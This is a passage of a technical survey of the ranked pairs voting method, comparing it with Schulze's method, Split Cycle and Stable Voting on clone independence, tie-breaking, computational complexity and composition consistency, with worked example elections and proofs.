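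Under Split Cycle, only c's win over d counts as a defeat, because its margin is 3 and d's strongest path back to c has a strength of 1. Every other win with a margin of 3 is in a cycle whose margins are all 3, and every win with a margin of 1 has a path back that is at least as strong.

| Method | Winners with b′ | Winners without b′ |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranked pairs | a, b, b′, c, e, f | b, c, e, f |
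| Schulze's method | c | c |
| Split Cycle | a, b, b′, c, e, f | a, b, c, e, f |

Candidate a loses to f by 3 and to c by 1. Without b′, it still has the paths a → d → e → b → f and a → b → c. Both are strong enough, so a is immune. Ranked pairs cannot elect a without b′, because no single ranking can use b on both paths. Split Cycle considers f and c separately, so both paths can go through b.

When six of the seven candidates tie, most of the decision is still left to a tiebreaker. If a randomly chosen voter breaks the tie, as Tideman proposed, the clones together win with probability 1/9, with or without b′, and each of the other four tied candidates wins with probability 2/9.

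### Tideman's uniqueness conjecture

Tideman conjectured in 1987 that ranked pairs is the only anonymous and neutral function of the majority matrix that is monotonic, resolvable and independent of clones and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. He had already shown that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral, monotonic and resolvable. If the conjecture were true, ranked pairs would be the only way to extend majority rule to more candidates while keeping all these properties.

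Schulze's method is a counterexample. If it measures victories by their margins, it depends only on the majority matrix and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. A Condorcet winner has no arrows pointing at it, so no path leads to it, and it disqualifies every other candidate.

To see why monotonicity holds, suppose a voter moves a winner x up without reordering the other candidates. The change can affect only the first step of a path from x, which cannot get weaker, and the last step of a path to x, which cannot get stronger. So no candidate who failed to disqualify x before can do so now.

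Resolvability is harder to prove. Suppose w is one of several tied winners. For this argument, we follow Schulze in treating every margin as a link, even if it is zero or negative. This does not change who wins. We then add a ballot that ranks w first and the other candidates by the strength of their strongest path to w, largest first.

Every path from y to w includes a step from some candidate a, whose strongest path to w is no stronger than y's, to some candidate b that either is w or has a stronger path to w than y does. The margin of a over b is at most P(y,w), since otherwise a would have a stronger path to w than y does. The new ballot ranks b above a, so this margin falls by 1. P(y,w) therefore falls by at least 1 for every y. Since P(w,y) falls by at most 1, w still disqualifies everyone it disqualified before.

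The remaining candidates y are those for whom P(w,y) and P(y,w) both equal some number s. The ballot does not yet order candidates whose paths to w are equally strong. Among these, the ones w already disqualifies go first. The tied candidates follow, in increasing order of the minimum number of links, each with a margin of at least s, needed to reach them from the candidates above.

Every link of strength exactly s that w needs now runs from a higher-ranked to a lower-ranked candidate on the extra ballot, so it gains a vote. The path from w to y therefore still has a strength of at least s, while every path back is weaker than s, so w becomes the only winner. For example, in a three-way cycle a → b → c → a with equal margins, the extra ballot that elects a is a > b > c.

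Schulze's method therefore has every property in the conjecture, but it elects b in the four-candidate election where ranked pairs elects a. No two contests in that election have equal margins, so tie-breaking does not cause the difference.

Ties affect how the conjecture should be read, because Tideman had proved clone independence only for elections without certain ties. If the conjecture requires clone independence in every election, original ranked pairs does not qualify, as the 1989 counterexample shows. If it requires clone independence only in the elections Tideman's proof covered, ranked pairs qualifies but is not the only method that does.

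The repaired versions of ranked pairs do not make the conjecture true either. The version that breaks ties with one voter's ballot is not anonymous, and the version that accepts every candidate who would win if some voter's ballot broke the ties depends on more than the majority matrix.

Split Cycle is not resolvable, so it would not have refuted the conjecture. In the four-candidate election, one extra ballot can raise a's margin over b to at most 2, while b's path back to a still has a strength of at least 4, so no single extra ballot can make a the only winner.

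### What it costs to choose one winner

Holliday and Pacuit accept this failure because they consider it necessary for a more important property, which they call stability for winners. The property requires that a candidate who would win without some newcomer, and who beats that newcomer head-to-head, still wins when the newcomer enters.

In the four-candidate election, this property requires a and b to tie for the win. Without b, the other three candidates form a cycle in which a has the smallest defeat, so a wins, and a also beats b head-to-head. Without c, the remaining candidates form a cycle in which b has the smallest defeat, so b wins, and b also beats c head-to-head.

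Counting every ballot twice makes the gaps between the margins too large for one extra ballot to change their order, so the same reasoning still gives two winners. Holliday and Pacuit use elections of this kind to prove, more generally, that a rule cannot have both stability for winners and resolvability if its winners in a three-way cycle with different margins always include the candidate with the smallest defeat.

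Ranked pairs elects a, so b loses because c entered, even though b beats c and c does not win. This makes c a spoiler in Holliday and Pacuit's sense. Schulze's method elects b, so a loses because b entered, even though a beats b. Since b wins, it is not a spoiler, but Holliday and Pacuit give a five-candidate election in which Schulze's method does have a spoiler.

Their simulations suggest that this accounts for much of the difference. With seven candidates and 9 to 1,001 voters, Schulze's method violated stability for winners in more than half of the sampled elections in which it chose fewer winners than Split Cycle. For ranked pairs, the share was around 85% in tests with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters.

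Split Cycle also guarantees that adding voters who rank a winner first cannot make that candidate lose. Each such ballot reduces every margin against the candidate by 1 and weakens the candidate's paths back to its rivals by at most 1, so the candidate remains immune. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method lack this guarantee.

Split Cycle produces few additional ties when there are few candidates. Holliday and Pacuit estimate that, in very large electorates with random rankings, it averages 1.01 winners with 4 candidates, 1.16 with 10 and 1.62 with 30. With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, it produced more than one winner in only about 1% more of the elections than Schulze's method did.

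Holliday and Pacuit also object to how Schulze's method eliminates candidates. In the 1989 election, b beats c by one vote, but c disqualifies b because of a path through d and e. They think this would be hard to justify to b's supporters. In Split Cycle, one candidate can defeat another only with a direct majority. But a group that needs a single winner must also break ties, and losing a lottery may be just as hard to explain to b's supporters.

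### Stable Voting

*Stable Voting* (2021), also by Holliday and Pacuit, describes a method meant to choose one winner while keeping most of the stability. The method lists every pairing of a candidate x who is undefeated under Split Cycle with another candidate y, from x's largest margin over y to the smallest. The winner is the x in the first pairing where x would win under Stable Voting if y withdrew. If several such pairings share that margin, their x's tie.

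In the four-candidate election, the first pairing is a over c, by 11 votes. Without c, the winner would be b rather than a, so the method skips this pairing and elects b from the next one, b over c, by 5 votes. Candidate a has a similar claim, since it would win without b, but it beats b by only one vote.

The method has a single winner whenever no two margins are equal. In the simulations in *Stable Voting*, its ties became less common with more candidates, while ties under many other methods became more common.

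Stable Voting is independent of clones if no margin is zero and the only equal margins are those that clones must have against the same outsider. The proof is by induction on the number of candidates and compares the full election with one in which a stand-in replaces the clones. Withdrawing an outsider has the same effect on both elections. Withdrawing a clone from the full election leaves one that still matches the stand-in election, so the additional pairings can help only the stand-in election's winner, or a clone if the stand-in wins.

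Other ties can break this guarantee, even with three voters. Suppose they rank a > a′ > b > c, b > c > a > a′, and c > a > a′ > b. Without a′, the other three candidates form a cycle with equal margins and all tie. With a′ on the ballot, the pairing of a over a′ comes first, with a margin of 3. Since a is among the winners without a′, a wins alone, so a tied candidate can win outright by nominating an inferior clone.

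Stable Voting is also much harder to compute than the other two methods, because it has to solve many smaller elections to find the winner of the full one. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) places the problem among the hardest that are solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input size.

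## Versions of ranked pairs and the cost of computing tied winners (2009 to 2019)

When all the margins are different and nonzero, ranked pairs is a single rule. When some margins are equal, the name covers several rules that can elect different candidates, and authors do not always say which one they mean. Brill and Fischer suspect that this confusion is why nobody before 2012 had studied how hard it is to compute the winners. The confusion continued in 2025, when Döring and colleagues wrote that Tideman originally used a fixed but arbitrary tie order, although the 1987 rule does not fix one.

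The main versions differ in where the tie order comes from:

- Original ranked pairs tries every tie order.
- A fixed list of candidates or pairs breaks ties in the same way at every election. Brill and Fischer say that computer scientists study this version most often.
- One voter's ballot supplies the tie order before the count, as in the 1989 repair.
- One voter chooses among the tied winners of original ranked pairs after the count.
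- Every voter's ballot takes a turn as the tie-breaking ballot, and everyone who wins with at least one of them is a winner, as Tideman later suggested.

A version can also use a random draw to select the voter, put the tied pairs in order, or give each ballot a tiny extra weight. In the table, neutrality, anonymity and independence of clones for these versions are conditions on the candidates' chances of winning.

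| Version | Neutral | Anonymous | Independent of clones | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tie order (original) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fixed list | no | yes | no | yes |
| One voter's ballot, before the count | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One voter's choice among tied winners | yes | no | no | no |
| Random voter's ballot, before the count | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random voter's choice among tied winners | yes | yes | no | no |
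| Random order of tied pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tiny random weights on ballots | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All winners over all voters' ballots | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If two voters disagree about two candidates, a rule that names one winner without a random draw must favor either a candidate or a voter. The last version in the table avoids this by allowing ties. It needs only a count of each distinct ballot, and in the 1989 election it elects b, c and e whether or not b′ stands. But it fails composition consistency, the stronger axiom about which clone should win.

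### Why a fixed list fails

Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking list can also fail clone independence in the three-voter election where Stable Voting rewards an inferior clone. The ballots are a > a′ > b > c, b > c > a > a′, and c > a > a′ > b. Candidate a beats its clone a′ by 3. Both clones beat b, b beats c, and c beats both clones, each by 1.

Now suppose the organizers drew up the list a, b, c, a′ before the election, and derive the order of pairs from it in the same way as the 1989 method does from a ballot:

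| Margin | Arrows, in order | Action | Locked path that forces a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a → a′ | lock | |
| 1 | a → b, c → a | lock | |
| 1 | b → c | refuse | c → a → b |
| 1 | a′ → b, c → a′ | lock | |

The ranking is c > a > a′ > b, so c wins. If a withdraws, the list becomes b, c, a′. The procedure locks b → c and a′ → b, then skips c → a′ because of the path a′ → b → c. The ranking is now a′ > b > c, so removing one clone has changed the winner from an outsider, c, to the other clone, a′.

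In a three-way cycle with equal margins, ranked pairs with this ordering considers the contest between the two lower candidates on the list last and rejects its arrow, so the winner is whoever beats the candidate at the top. When a is at the top, c wins. When a leaves, b moves to the top, and a′ wins because it beats b.

The first voter's ballot avoids the problem because it keeps the clones together. When a leaves, a′ takes over the top position, and the ranking changes from c > a > a′ > b to c > a′ > b, so c still wins.

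Eight of the 24 possible lists fail in this election, those with a clone first and an outsider second. But every list of four or more candidates fails in some election. The voters might treat the list's first and fourth candidates as clones and cast ballots with the same pattern as these, with any other candidates at the bottom.

A fixed list of pairs also fails. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, the procedure leaves out the arrow for whichever pair comes last on the list. Among any four candidates, one of the six pairs, {p,q}, comes last. If the other two candidates are r and s, {p,q} is also the last pair among p, q and r and among p, q and s.

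If q and s are clones, the election without s and the election without q can agree only if {p,s} is the last pair among p, r and s. If q and r are clones instead, by the same reasoning, {p,r} must be the last pair among p, r and s for the elections without r and without q to agree. These two pairs cannot both be last, so for at least one of these sets of clones, the winner depends on which clone withdraws, and the result with both clones present cannot match both smaller elections.

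### Letting chance decide

Ordering the tied pairs at random treats all voters and all candidates alike, but adding a clone can still change the other candidates' chances of winning. In the three-voter election without a′, each candidate wins with probability 1/3. With a′, five arrows have a margin of 1. Across their 120 possible orders, c wins with probability 1/2, a with probability 19/60 and b with probability 11/60. The clone creates more paths from c to b, so the procedure is more likely to reject b → c.

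Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) discuss random choices of this kind in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*. They see some appeal in giving a better chance to a candidate with more routes to victory, but point out that the chances depend on how one divides the procedure into steps. This example shows that some of those routes may exist only because of a clone.

They propose giving every ballot an extra weight, positive or negative, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and then running the rule once. The weights must be too small to reverse any existing difference between margins. In the three-voter election, the voter with the largest weight then opposes the arrow, or pair of arrows, with the smallest margin. The procedure leaves out that arrow or pair, and that voter's first choice wins. So a, b and c each win with probability 1/3, whether or not a′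 runs.

The 1989 method with a random voter gives the same probabilities but in a stranger way. The first voter's ballot elects c, the second's elects a, and the third's elects b. If a′ withdraws, each of these candidates is the last choice of the voter whose ballot elects them.

Adding weight to existing ballots cannot separate clones, because it introduces no new rankings. Withdrawing a clone does not change the weights either. If the new margins all differ from one another, except where the clones force them to be equal, Tideman's 1987 proof applies.

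Freeman and colleagues found that two similar schemes are not independent of clones. One gives a random weight to every possible ranking, including rankings that nobody cast and that may separate the clones. The other draws one uniform random number for each group of identical ballots and multiplies it by the size of the group. Adding a clone can split a group in two, and two draws combined don't have the same effect as one. Independent normal weights avoid this because their sum is also normal, with a spread that depends only on the number of voters.

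### Why the original rule accepts every tie order

Brill and Fischer note that the approach behind original ranked pairs is also called parallel-universes tie-breaking, and they credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia. Each tie order is a separate universe, and a candidate who wins in at least one of them counts as a winner. These winners are exactly the candidates who could win an election whose tie order is not yet known.

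Freeman and colleagues give a deeper justification. Like Tideman, they picture each election as a point in a space whose coordinates are the numbers of voters with each ranking. Ranked pairs runs without a tie at almost every point, so one can ask how to extend it to the rest. They impose two conditions:

1. If a candidate wins at points arbitrarily close to an election, it also wins in that election.
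2. If a candidate wins in an election, it also wins in more than a negligible share of the elections around it, however small the neighborhood.

They prove that accepting every tie order is the only way to meet both conditions without changing the result of any untied election.

Original ranked pairs is not independent of clones, so any version that is independent of clones and still returns a set of winners must violate one of the two conditions.

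The 1989 election shows why. By the argument that proves resolvability, adding a single ballot a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f would make a the only winner, even if a million voters had cast each of the original nine ballots. The first condition therefore requires a to be among the winners of the original election. But the extra ballot ranks c, d and e between b and b′, so b and b′ are no longer clones. A clone-independent rule must treat an election with perfect clones as a special case, rather than as the limit of elections with almost-perfect clones, as the original rule does.

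### Why finding all the tied winners is hard

Some tasks remain easy under original ranked pairs. Running the procedure with any tie order finds one winner, and testing whether a proposed ranking is a stack shows whether some tie order can produce it. But Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a particular candidate can win is NP-complete. A "yes" answer is easy to check given a suitable ranking, but a method that always found such a ranking quickly would give a fast method for every problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

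The proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle has several variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "v is true or w is false". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. For each variable, the election has four candidates, T, F, T′ and F′. It also has one candidate y for each clause, and a candidate d whose chances are in question. The margins are as follows:

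- For each variable, T beats F′ by 4, F beats T′ by 4, T′ beats T by 2, and F′ beats F by 2.
- T beats y by 2 if the clause for y allows the variable to be true, and F beats y by 2 if the clause allows it to be false.
- Every y beats d by 2, and d beats every T′ and F′ by 2.
- All other margins are zero.

All these margins are even, so Debord's theorem guarantees that suitable ballots exist.

The procedure first locks every arrow with a margin of 4, since these cannot form a cycle. For each variable, it then cannot lock both T′ → T and F′ → F, because that would complete the cycle T → F′ → F → T′ → T. The tie order determines which one it locks, with T′ → T representing "true" and F′ → F representing "false".

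For d to win, the procedure must reject every arrow from a clause candidate y to d, which it does only if a locked path already leads from d to y. Such a path must be either d → T′ → T → y or d → F′ → F → y, because a longer path through all four of a variable's candidates would need both of the arrows that cannot be locked together. The last arrow exists only if the chosen value satisfies the clause. So if d wins, the locked paths give values that satisfy every clause, and any variable that none of the paths uses can take either value.

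Conversely, suppose some choice of truth values makes every clause hold. A tie order for the arrows with a margin of 2 can put the arrows from d first, then T′ → T for each true variable and F′ → F for each false one, and then the arrows to the clause candidates. The procedure locks all of these, which gives d a path to every y, so it must then reject every y → d. In the final ranking, d is first and the clause candidates are last. Between them, each true variable contributes the block F > T′ > T > F′, and each false one contributes T > F′ > F > T′.

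A small example has the clauses "v is true or w is false", "v is true or w is true" and "v is false or w is true". All three hold only if both variables are true. The corresponding election has 12 candidates, and Debord's recipe needs 50 voters. In this election d can win, but only under tie orders that represent both variables as true. Adding the clause "v is false or w is false" makes the clauses impossible to satisfy together, so d cannot win the resulting election under any tie order.

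The version in which one voter chooses among the tied winners has the same difficulty. The 1989 version avoids it by using only one tie order. River, a later method related to ranked pairs, locks at most one arrow into each candidate. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) gives a fast algorithm for finding all of River's tied winners.

### Unique winners and mistakes in earlier proofs

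Brill and Fischer also studied how hard it is to decide whether a candidate is the only winner. Here, "no" answers are easy to check, because a single ranking with another candidate at the top is enough. They state that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.

Their proof adds a candidate z who loses to d by 2 and beats everyone else by 4. Candidate z is meant to be the only winner exactly when the logic puzzle has no solution. The construction fails as printed, because d can always reach a clause candidate y by the path d → z → y. A tie order that puts d → z first among the arrows with a margin of 2 therefore lets d win even if the puzzle has no solution.

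The theorem is still true, and a small change repairs the proof. The change leaves d's margin over z at 2 and raises every other nonzero margin by 2. The procedure now considers d → z after all the other arrows, so d → z cannot block an arrow from a clause candidate. If the puzzle has no solution, then under every tie order the procedure locks at least one arrow y → d. The path z → y → d then rules out d → z, and z wins. If the puzzle has a solution, then under some tie order the procedure rejects every y → d and locks d → z, and d wins.

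The hardness of finding winners exposed mistakes in two earlier papers. In 2009, Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a group of voters can make a given candidate the only ranked pairs winner. In 2011, Xia and Conitzer claimed the same about deciding whether incomplete ballots can be filled in so that a given candidate is the only winner.

Both papers correctly showed that their problems were hard, but their arguments that "yes" answers were easy to check were wrong because they relied on being able to find the winners quickly once all the ballots were known. Brill and Fischer showed that both problems are coNP-hard as well as NP-hard, so the original claims would be true only if NP and coNP were the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

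### The cost of one tie order

When a fixed order or a single voter's ballot breaks ties, ranked pairs runs in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Large elections can still be a problem. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2025) shows that finding the ranked pairs winner is P-complete, so dividing the work efficiently among many processors is unlikely to be possible. This result also covers the special tie orders that make ranked pairs independent of clones.

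The proof starts with a problem already known to be P-complete. A process goes through the arrows of a directed graph in a given order and adds each one unless it would close a cycle, and the problem is to decide whether it adds a particular arrow u → v. To turn this into an election, the proof replaces that arrow with u → x and x → v, where x is a new candidate. The arrow x → v has the largest margin, and u → x has the margin that u → v would have had. All other contests involving x are ties, which the tie order settles in x's favor. So x wins exactly when the procedure leaves out u → x, which happens exactly when the original process would have left out u → v.

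An earlier proof in the 2018 version of the paper was wrong. Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra found the error and supplied this one.

Schulze's method is much better suited to parallel computation because searching for a strong path does not depend on a long sequence of earlier decisions. Csar and colleagues used it on rankings built from Spotify's daily music charts, with up to 18,400 candidates, and computed the winners within minutes.

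### Searching for all the tied winners

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Brill and Fischer expected the winners to be easy to compute in most elections with many voters. *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (Wang, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a careful search could find all the tied winners in practice.

Their algorithms explore the possible sets of locked arrows as branches of a tree and keep a list of the winners found so far. A candidate with an incoming arrow can no longer win, so the search abandons a branch once every candidate without an incoming arrow is already on the list. The search can also divide the arrows into groups that share no cycles and solve each group separately.

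Trying 200 random tie orders before the search fills much of the list early. The table shows average times on the hard elections from their simulations, which had ten candidates and ten voters:

| Search method | Seconds to find the last winner | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow at a time | 0.28 | 7.66 |
| One tier of equal margins at a time | 6.41 | 7.71 |
| One arrow at a time, after 200 random tie orders | 0.05 | 7.53 |
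| One tier at a time, after 200 random tie orders | 0.08 | 2.87 |

When the search tries random tie orders first, it finds all the winners in less than a tenth of a second on average. It spends nearly all the remaining time proving that there are no others. A committee that only wants a list of tied winners that is probably complete could stop much earlier, but a losing candidate might reasonably ask for the proof.

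Abandoning branches is essential, because a basic search without this shortcut finished only 531 elections before it got stuck, and took an average of 125 seconds on each. The shortcut reduced the average to about two seconds. A neural network that predicted which branches might contain new winners was less useful than counting the possible new winners in each branch.

Wang and colleagues also wrote the definition of a stack as linear constraints for a standard optimization program. On 1,000 hard elections, their search was 29 times faster on average, but the optimization program was faster in 16 cases. They suggest keeping the program as a fallback for elections that the search cannot solve.

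Memory is the main limit on the search. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, each of which can have an arrow in either direction or none, so there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible states. The search visits only a small fraction of them, but Wang and colleagues still could not go beyond ten candidates in their simulations with equal numbers of voters and candidates. The difficulty of finding all the winners also limited Holliday and Pacuit's comparison of ranked pairs with Split Cycle.

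### How often the tie order matters

Real elections are usually easier. In Wang and colleagues' real-world data, the search took an average of 0.018 seconds for elections with complete rankings and 1.33 seconds for those with incomplete ones. These averages leave out elections with thousands of candidates and very few ballots, which exhausted the computer's memory.

Xia used the 307 elections with complete rankings to compare how often ranked pairs and other rules produce ties:

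| Rule | Elections with several winners |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% |
| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Minimax, Schulze's method and ranked pairs | 6.8% each |
| Instant-runoff voting | 7.5% |

Minimax and Schulze's method tie just as often as ranked pairs, even though they do not lock arrows one at a time. This suggests that most of the ties come from coincidences that would affect any rule based on margins, such as a zero margin between the two leading candidates. Xia cautions against applying the percentages to presidential elections, since the data come from many kinds of vote.

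Xia showed that, with random rankings, the chance of a four-way tie under minimax or Schulze's method eventually shrinks by a factor of about eight each time the number of voters quadruples. For ranked pairs with at least 14 candidates, it shrinks by a factor of no more than about four. Under ranked pairs, two separate choices between tied arrows can lead to four different winners, while a four-way tie under minimax takes three coincidences because four candidates must have equal largest defeats.

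Even rare ties can affect how people vote. Freeman and colleagues point out that a strategic voter cares only about situations where one ballot could change the result. Those are ties and near-ties, so the tie-breaking method can influence such a voter's ballot even if the election turns out not to be close.

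## Choosing the right clone (1996 to 2025)

A rule can be independent of clones and still elect the wrong clone. In the twelve-voter election from the first section, instant-runoff voting elects a₁ whether or not its clone a₂ runs, yet nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁. All three voters who prefer a₁ rank it first. Seven of the nine who prefer a₂ rank b or c first, so a₂ has only two first-place votes and is eliminated in the first round.

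In 1996, Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed composition consistency, a stronger axiom that does determine which clone should win. They seem not to have known about Tideman's work, according to Berker and colleagues, and many later authors called the two axioms similar without working out how they were related.

### Choosing in two stages

A clone decomposition divides the candidates into groups, each of which is either a clone set or a single candidate. Since no voter ranks an outsider inside a clone set, every ballot also gives a ranking of the groups. The winners can then be chosen in two stages:

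1. Treat each group as one candidate and apply the voting rule to the voters' rankings of the groups.
2. Within each winning group, apply the same rule to all the ballots, ignoring everyone outside the group.

A neutral rule is composition-consistent if, for all ballots and all decompositions, this procedure elects the same candidates as the rule does directly. Instant-runoff voting is not composition-consistent because it elects a₁ directly, while in the procedure the group of a₁ and a₂ wins the first stage and a₂ beats a₁ by 9 to 3 in the second.

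Composition consistency implies independence of clones. Suppose a member of clone set C withdraws. If the members of C form one group and each other candidate forms a separate group, the first stage is the same before and after the withdrawal, except for the name of one group. A neutral rule's result doesn't depend on names, so the same groups win.

An outsider is a two-stage winner exactly when it wins the first stage, so it wins in both elections or in neither. The second stage always elects at least one member of a winning group, so some clone is a two-stage winner exactly when the group wins the first stage, which also happens in both elections or in neither. A composition-consistent rule elects exactly the two-stage winners, so it meets both of Tideman's conditions.

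Composition consistency also has a version for rules that give each candidate a probability of winning, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) restates. In an example from *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), a rule gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each when they are the only candidates. When the only candidates are b and its clone b′, the rule gives b 2/3 and b′ 1/3. With all three candidates, composition consistency requires b and b′ to split b's original 1/2 in the same proportions, which gives 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. Independence of clones would allow b and b′ to split that 1/2 in any way.

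### How Schulze's method and Split Cycle miss the better clone

Berker and colleagues use an election with 15 voters:

- Six rank b > c > a > d, and five rank d > c > b > a.
- Two rank a > d > b > c, and two rank a > d > c > b.

The candidates b and c are clones, and the margins are as follows:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −7 | −7 | 5 |
| b | 7 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| c | 7 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
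| d | −5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

As a group, b and c beat a by 7, a beats d by 5, and d beats the group by 3. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle would all elect the group in the first stage, because its only defeat is the smallest in the cycle. In the second stage, b beats c by 8 votes to 7. So b should win alone, but Schulze's method and Split Cycle declare a tie between b and c.

Both methods ignore the arrow b → c. Under Schulze's method, the strongest path from b to c is b → a → d → c, with strength 3, so the direct arrow with a margin of 1 makes no difference. The path c → a → d → b also has strength 3, so neither clone disqualifies the other. Under Split Cycle, b → c is the weakest arrow in the cycle b → c → a → d → b, so the method drops it.

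Ranked pairs locks b → a, c → a and a → d, then rejects d → b and d → c. When it reaches b → c, no locked path leads from c to b, so it locks that arrow too. The ranking is b > c > a > d, and b wins. Split Cycle also discards d → b, because it is the weakest arrow in b → a → d → b, but still counts it as part of the cycle that cancels b → c.

The margins determine when this happens for any pair of clones. Apart from the direct arrow, every path between the two clones passes through other candidates. The strongest such path has the same strength s in both directions, because the clones have the same margins against every other candidate. If one clone beats the other by m, both methods count that victory only if m is greater than s. Here m is 1 and s is 3. In the 48-voter election, where both methods declare a tie between v and w, m is 2 and s is 14.

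These ties don't become less likely as the electorate grows. If every group in the 15-voter election were a million times larger, b would beat c by a million votes and the two would still tie under Schulze's method. One more ballot, c > a > d > b, would then make c the only winner, because it would raise the strength of c's path to b to 3,000,001 and reduce the strength of b's path to c to 2,999,999. Ranked pairs would still elect b. The added ballot separates the clones, so composition consistency no longer applies, but electing c would be hard to defend when b beats it by 999,999 votes.

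### Rules that ignore the size of majorities

Laffond, Lainé and Laslier were mainly interested in tournaments, which are majority graphs that have no ties and don't record margins. Elkind and colleagues list their results. The composition-consistent rules include the uncovered set, which contains every candidate whom no other candidate covers. The rules that fail composition consistency include Copeland's, every rule that awards points for positions on the ballot, and the top cycle, which is the Smith set of a tournament.

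In the 15-voter election, for example, the top cycle contains all four candidates. Two-stage choice would exclude c, because the three groups tie in the first stage but b beats c in the second. The uncovered set also excludes c, because b beats c and also beats a, the only candidate c beats.

When some margins are zero, the result depends on how one extends the definition. Under Gillies's version, y eliminates x if y beats x and every candidate who beats y also beats x. Under Fishburn's version, y eliminates x if every candidate who beats y also beats x and at least one candidate who beats x does not beat y, even if y does not beat x.

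Suppose candidate a ties with each of three clones, and the clones beat one another in a cycle. Nobody beats a, so under Fishburn's version a eliminates all three clones and wins alone. If one clone withdraws, nobody beats the stronger of the remaining two, so that clone and a both win. Fishburn's version is therefore not even independent of clones. Under Gillies's version, a eliminates nobody because it beats nobody, and Berker and colleagues proved that this version is composition-consistent. But it has a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, so it never picks a single winner from a majority cycle at the top.

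### Ranked pairs with a fixed ballot

Ranked pairs can resolve such cycles and is composition-consistent if one voter's ballot breaks the ties, as in the 1989 repair. Berker and colleagues prove this with a stricter definition of a stack, based on the exact order in which the procedure considers arrows.

Their priority order contains both arrows between every two candidates. As in the 1989 count, margins decide the order first, and the voter's ballot settles equal and zero margins. A ranking is a stack relative to this order if, whenever x is above y, there is a downward path from x to y whose arrows all come before y → x in the order.

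The procedure rejects an arrow only after it has locked a path in the opposite direction, so its ranking is both an ordinary stack and a stack of this kind.

No other ranking is a stack relative to the same order. Suppose another ranking R is one, and let y → x be the first locked arrow that contradicts it. In R, a downward path leads from x to y, and the procedure considered every link in that path before y → x. It cannot have locked them all, because y → x would then have closed a cycle. So it refused some link u → v because a locked path led from v to u. R ranks u above v, so that locked path must contain an arrow that contradicts R. The procedure locked this arrow before y → x, which contradicts the choice of y → x as the first such arrow.

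For any clone decomposition, Zavist and Tideman's argument shows that the procedure's ranking keeps each group together, so it also ranks the groups. The next step is to show that the procedure would produce this same ranking for the groups themselves.

Suppose group X is above group Y. Let x be the lowest-ranked member of X and y the highest-ranked member of Y. A downward path leads from x to y, and all its links come before y → x. The path cannot contain any other member of X or Y. Removing the links inside other groups leaves a path from X to Y.

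Each remaining link must also come before Y → X in the priority order for the groups. A link with a margin larger than M(y,x) does, because merging clones does not change the margins between groups. If the margins are equal, the ballot breaks the tie by comparing candidates in the two pairs. The only members of X and Y involved are x and y, so any two different candidates the ballot compares belong to different groups. The ballot keeps each group together, so comparing the groups gives the same result. The ranking of the groups is therefore a stack, and the procedure would produce it.

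This step depends on how Zavist and Tideman derive the tie order from the ballot. In the six-voter example, the tie order based on sums put {x,z} after y's contest with one clone but before y's contest with the other, so merging the clones would leave the position of {x,z} undefined.

Finally, as with ordinary stacks, the downward paths between members of one group stay within the group. Removing the other candidates does not change the members' margins against one another or their order on the ballot. Their part of the ranking is therefore a stack for the group alone. The candidate at the top of the full ranking is the top member of the top group, who is the two-stage winner.

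Since composition consistency implies independence of clones, this proof also closes the gap in the 1989 argument. It also explains why b finishes above b′ in the seven-candidate election whichever ballot breaks the ties. Four of the nine ballots rank b′ above b, but b beats b′ when the two stand alone.

In the 15-voter election, the only equal margins are those that the clones make unavoidable. The tie order therefore makes no difference, and every version of ranked pairs chooses the right clone. This election shows that Schulze's method and Split Cycle can fail even without an accidental tie.

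### Treating all voters alike

A fixed ballot gives one voter a special role. The version that uses each ballot in turn and accepts all the resulting winners avoids this, but it is not composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues show this with two voters, one ranking a > b > c and the other c > b > a.

All the margins are zero, so each ballot elects its own first choice, and a and c tie. If a and b are treated as a group, the group ties with c in the first stage, and a and b tie in the second because each is ahead on one ballot. The two-stage winners are a, b and c, although b does not win directly.

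Two-stage choice adds b because the two stages can use different ballots. The group wins under the first voter's ballot, and b wins within the group under the second voter's ballot. If both stages use the same ballot, the winner is a or c, as before. The version is still independent of clones because each ballot on its own gives a clone-independent rule.

Drawing the tie-breaking ballot at random does not help. With these two voters, a and c each win with probability 1/2. If each stage has its own draw, a and b each win with probability 1/4, and c wins with probability 1/2.

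A rule that returns complete rankings is composition-consistent if it gives the same results as ranking the groups and then replacing each group with a ranking of its members, in every combination the rule allows. Ranked pairs with a fixed ballot meets this condition too, since the proof above applies to every group, but Berker and colleagues proved that no anonymous rule of this kind can.

The proof uses the same two ballots. When two voters disagree about two candidates, an anonymous and neutral rule must return both possible orders. In this election, both {a, b} and {b, c} are clone sets, so one can group the candidates in two ways:

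| Group | Rankings that composition consistency requires |
|---|---|
| a and b | a > b > c, b > a > c, c > a > b, c > b > a |
| b and c | a > b > c, a > c > b, b > c > a, c > b > a |

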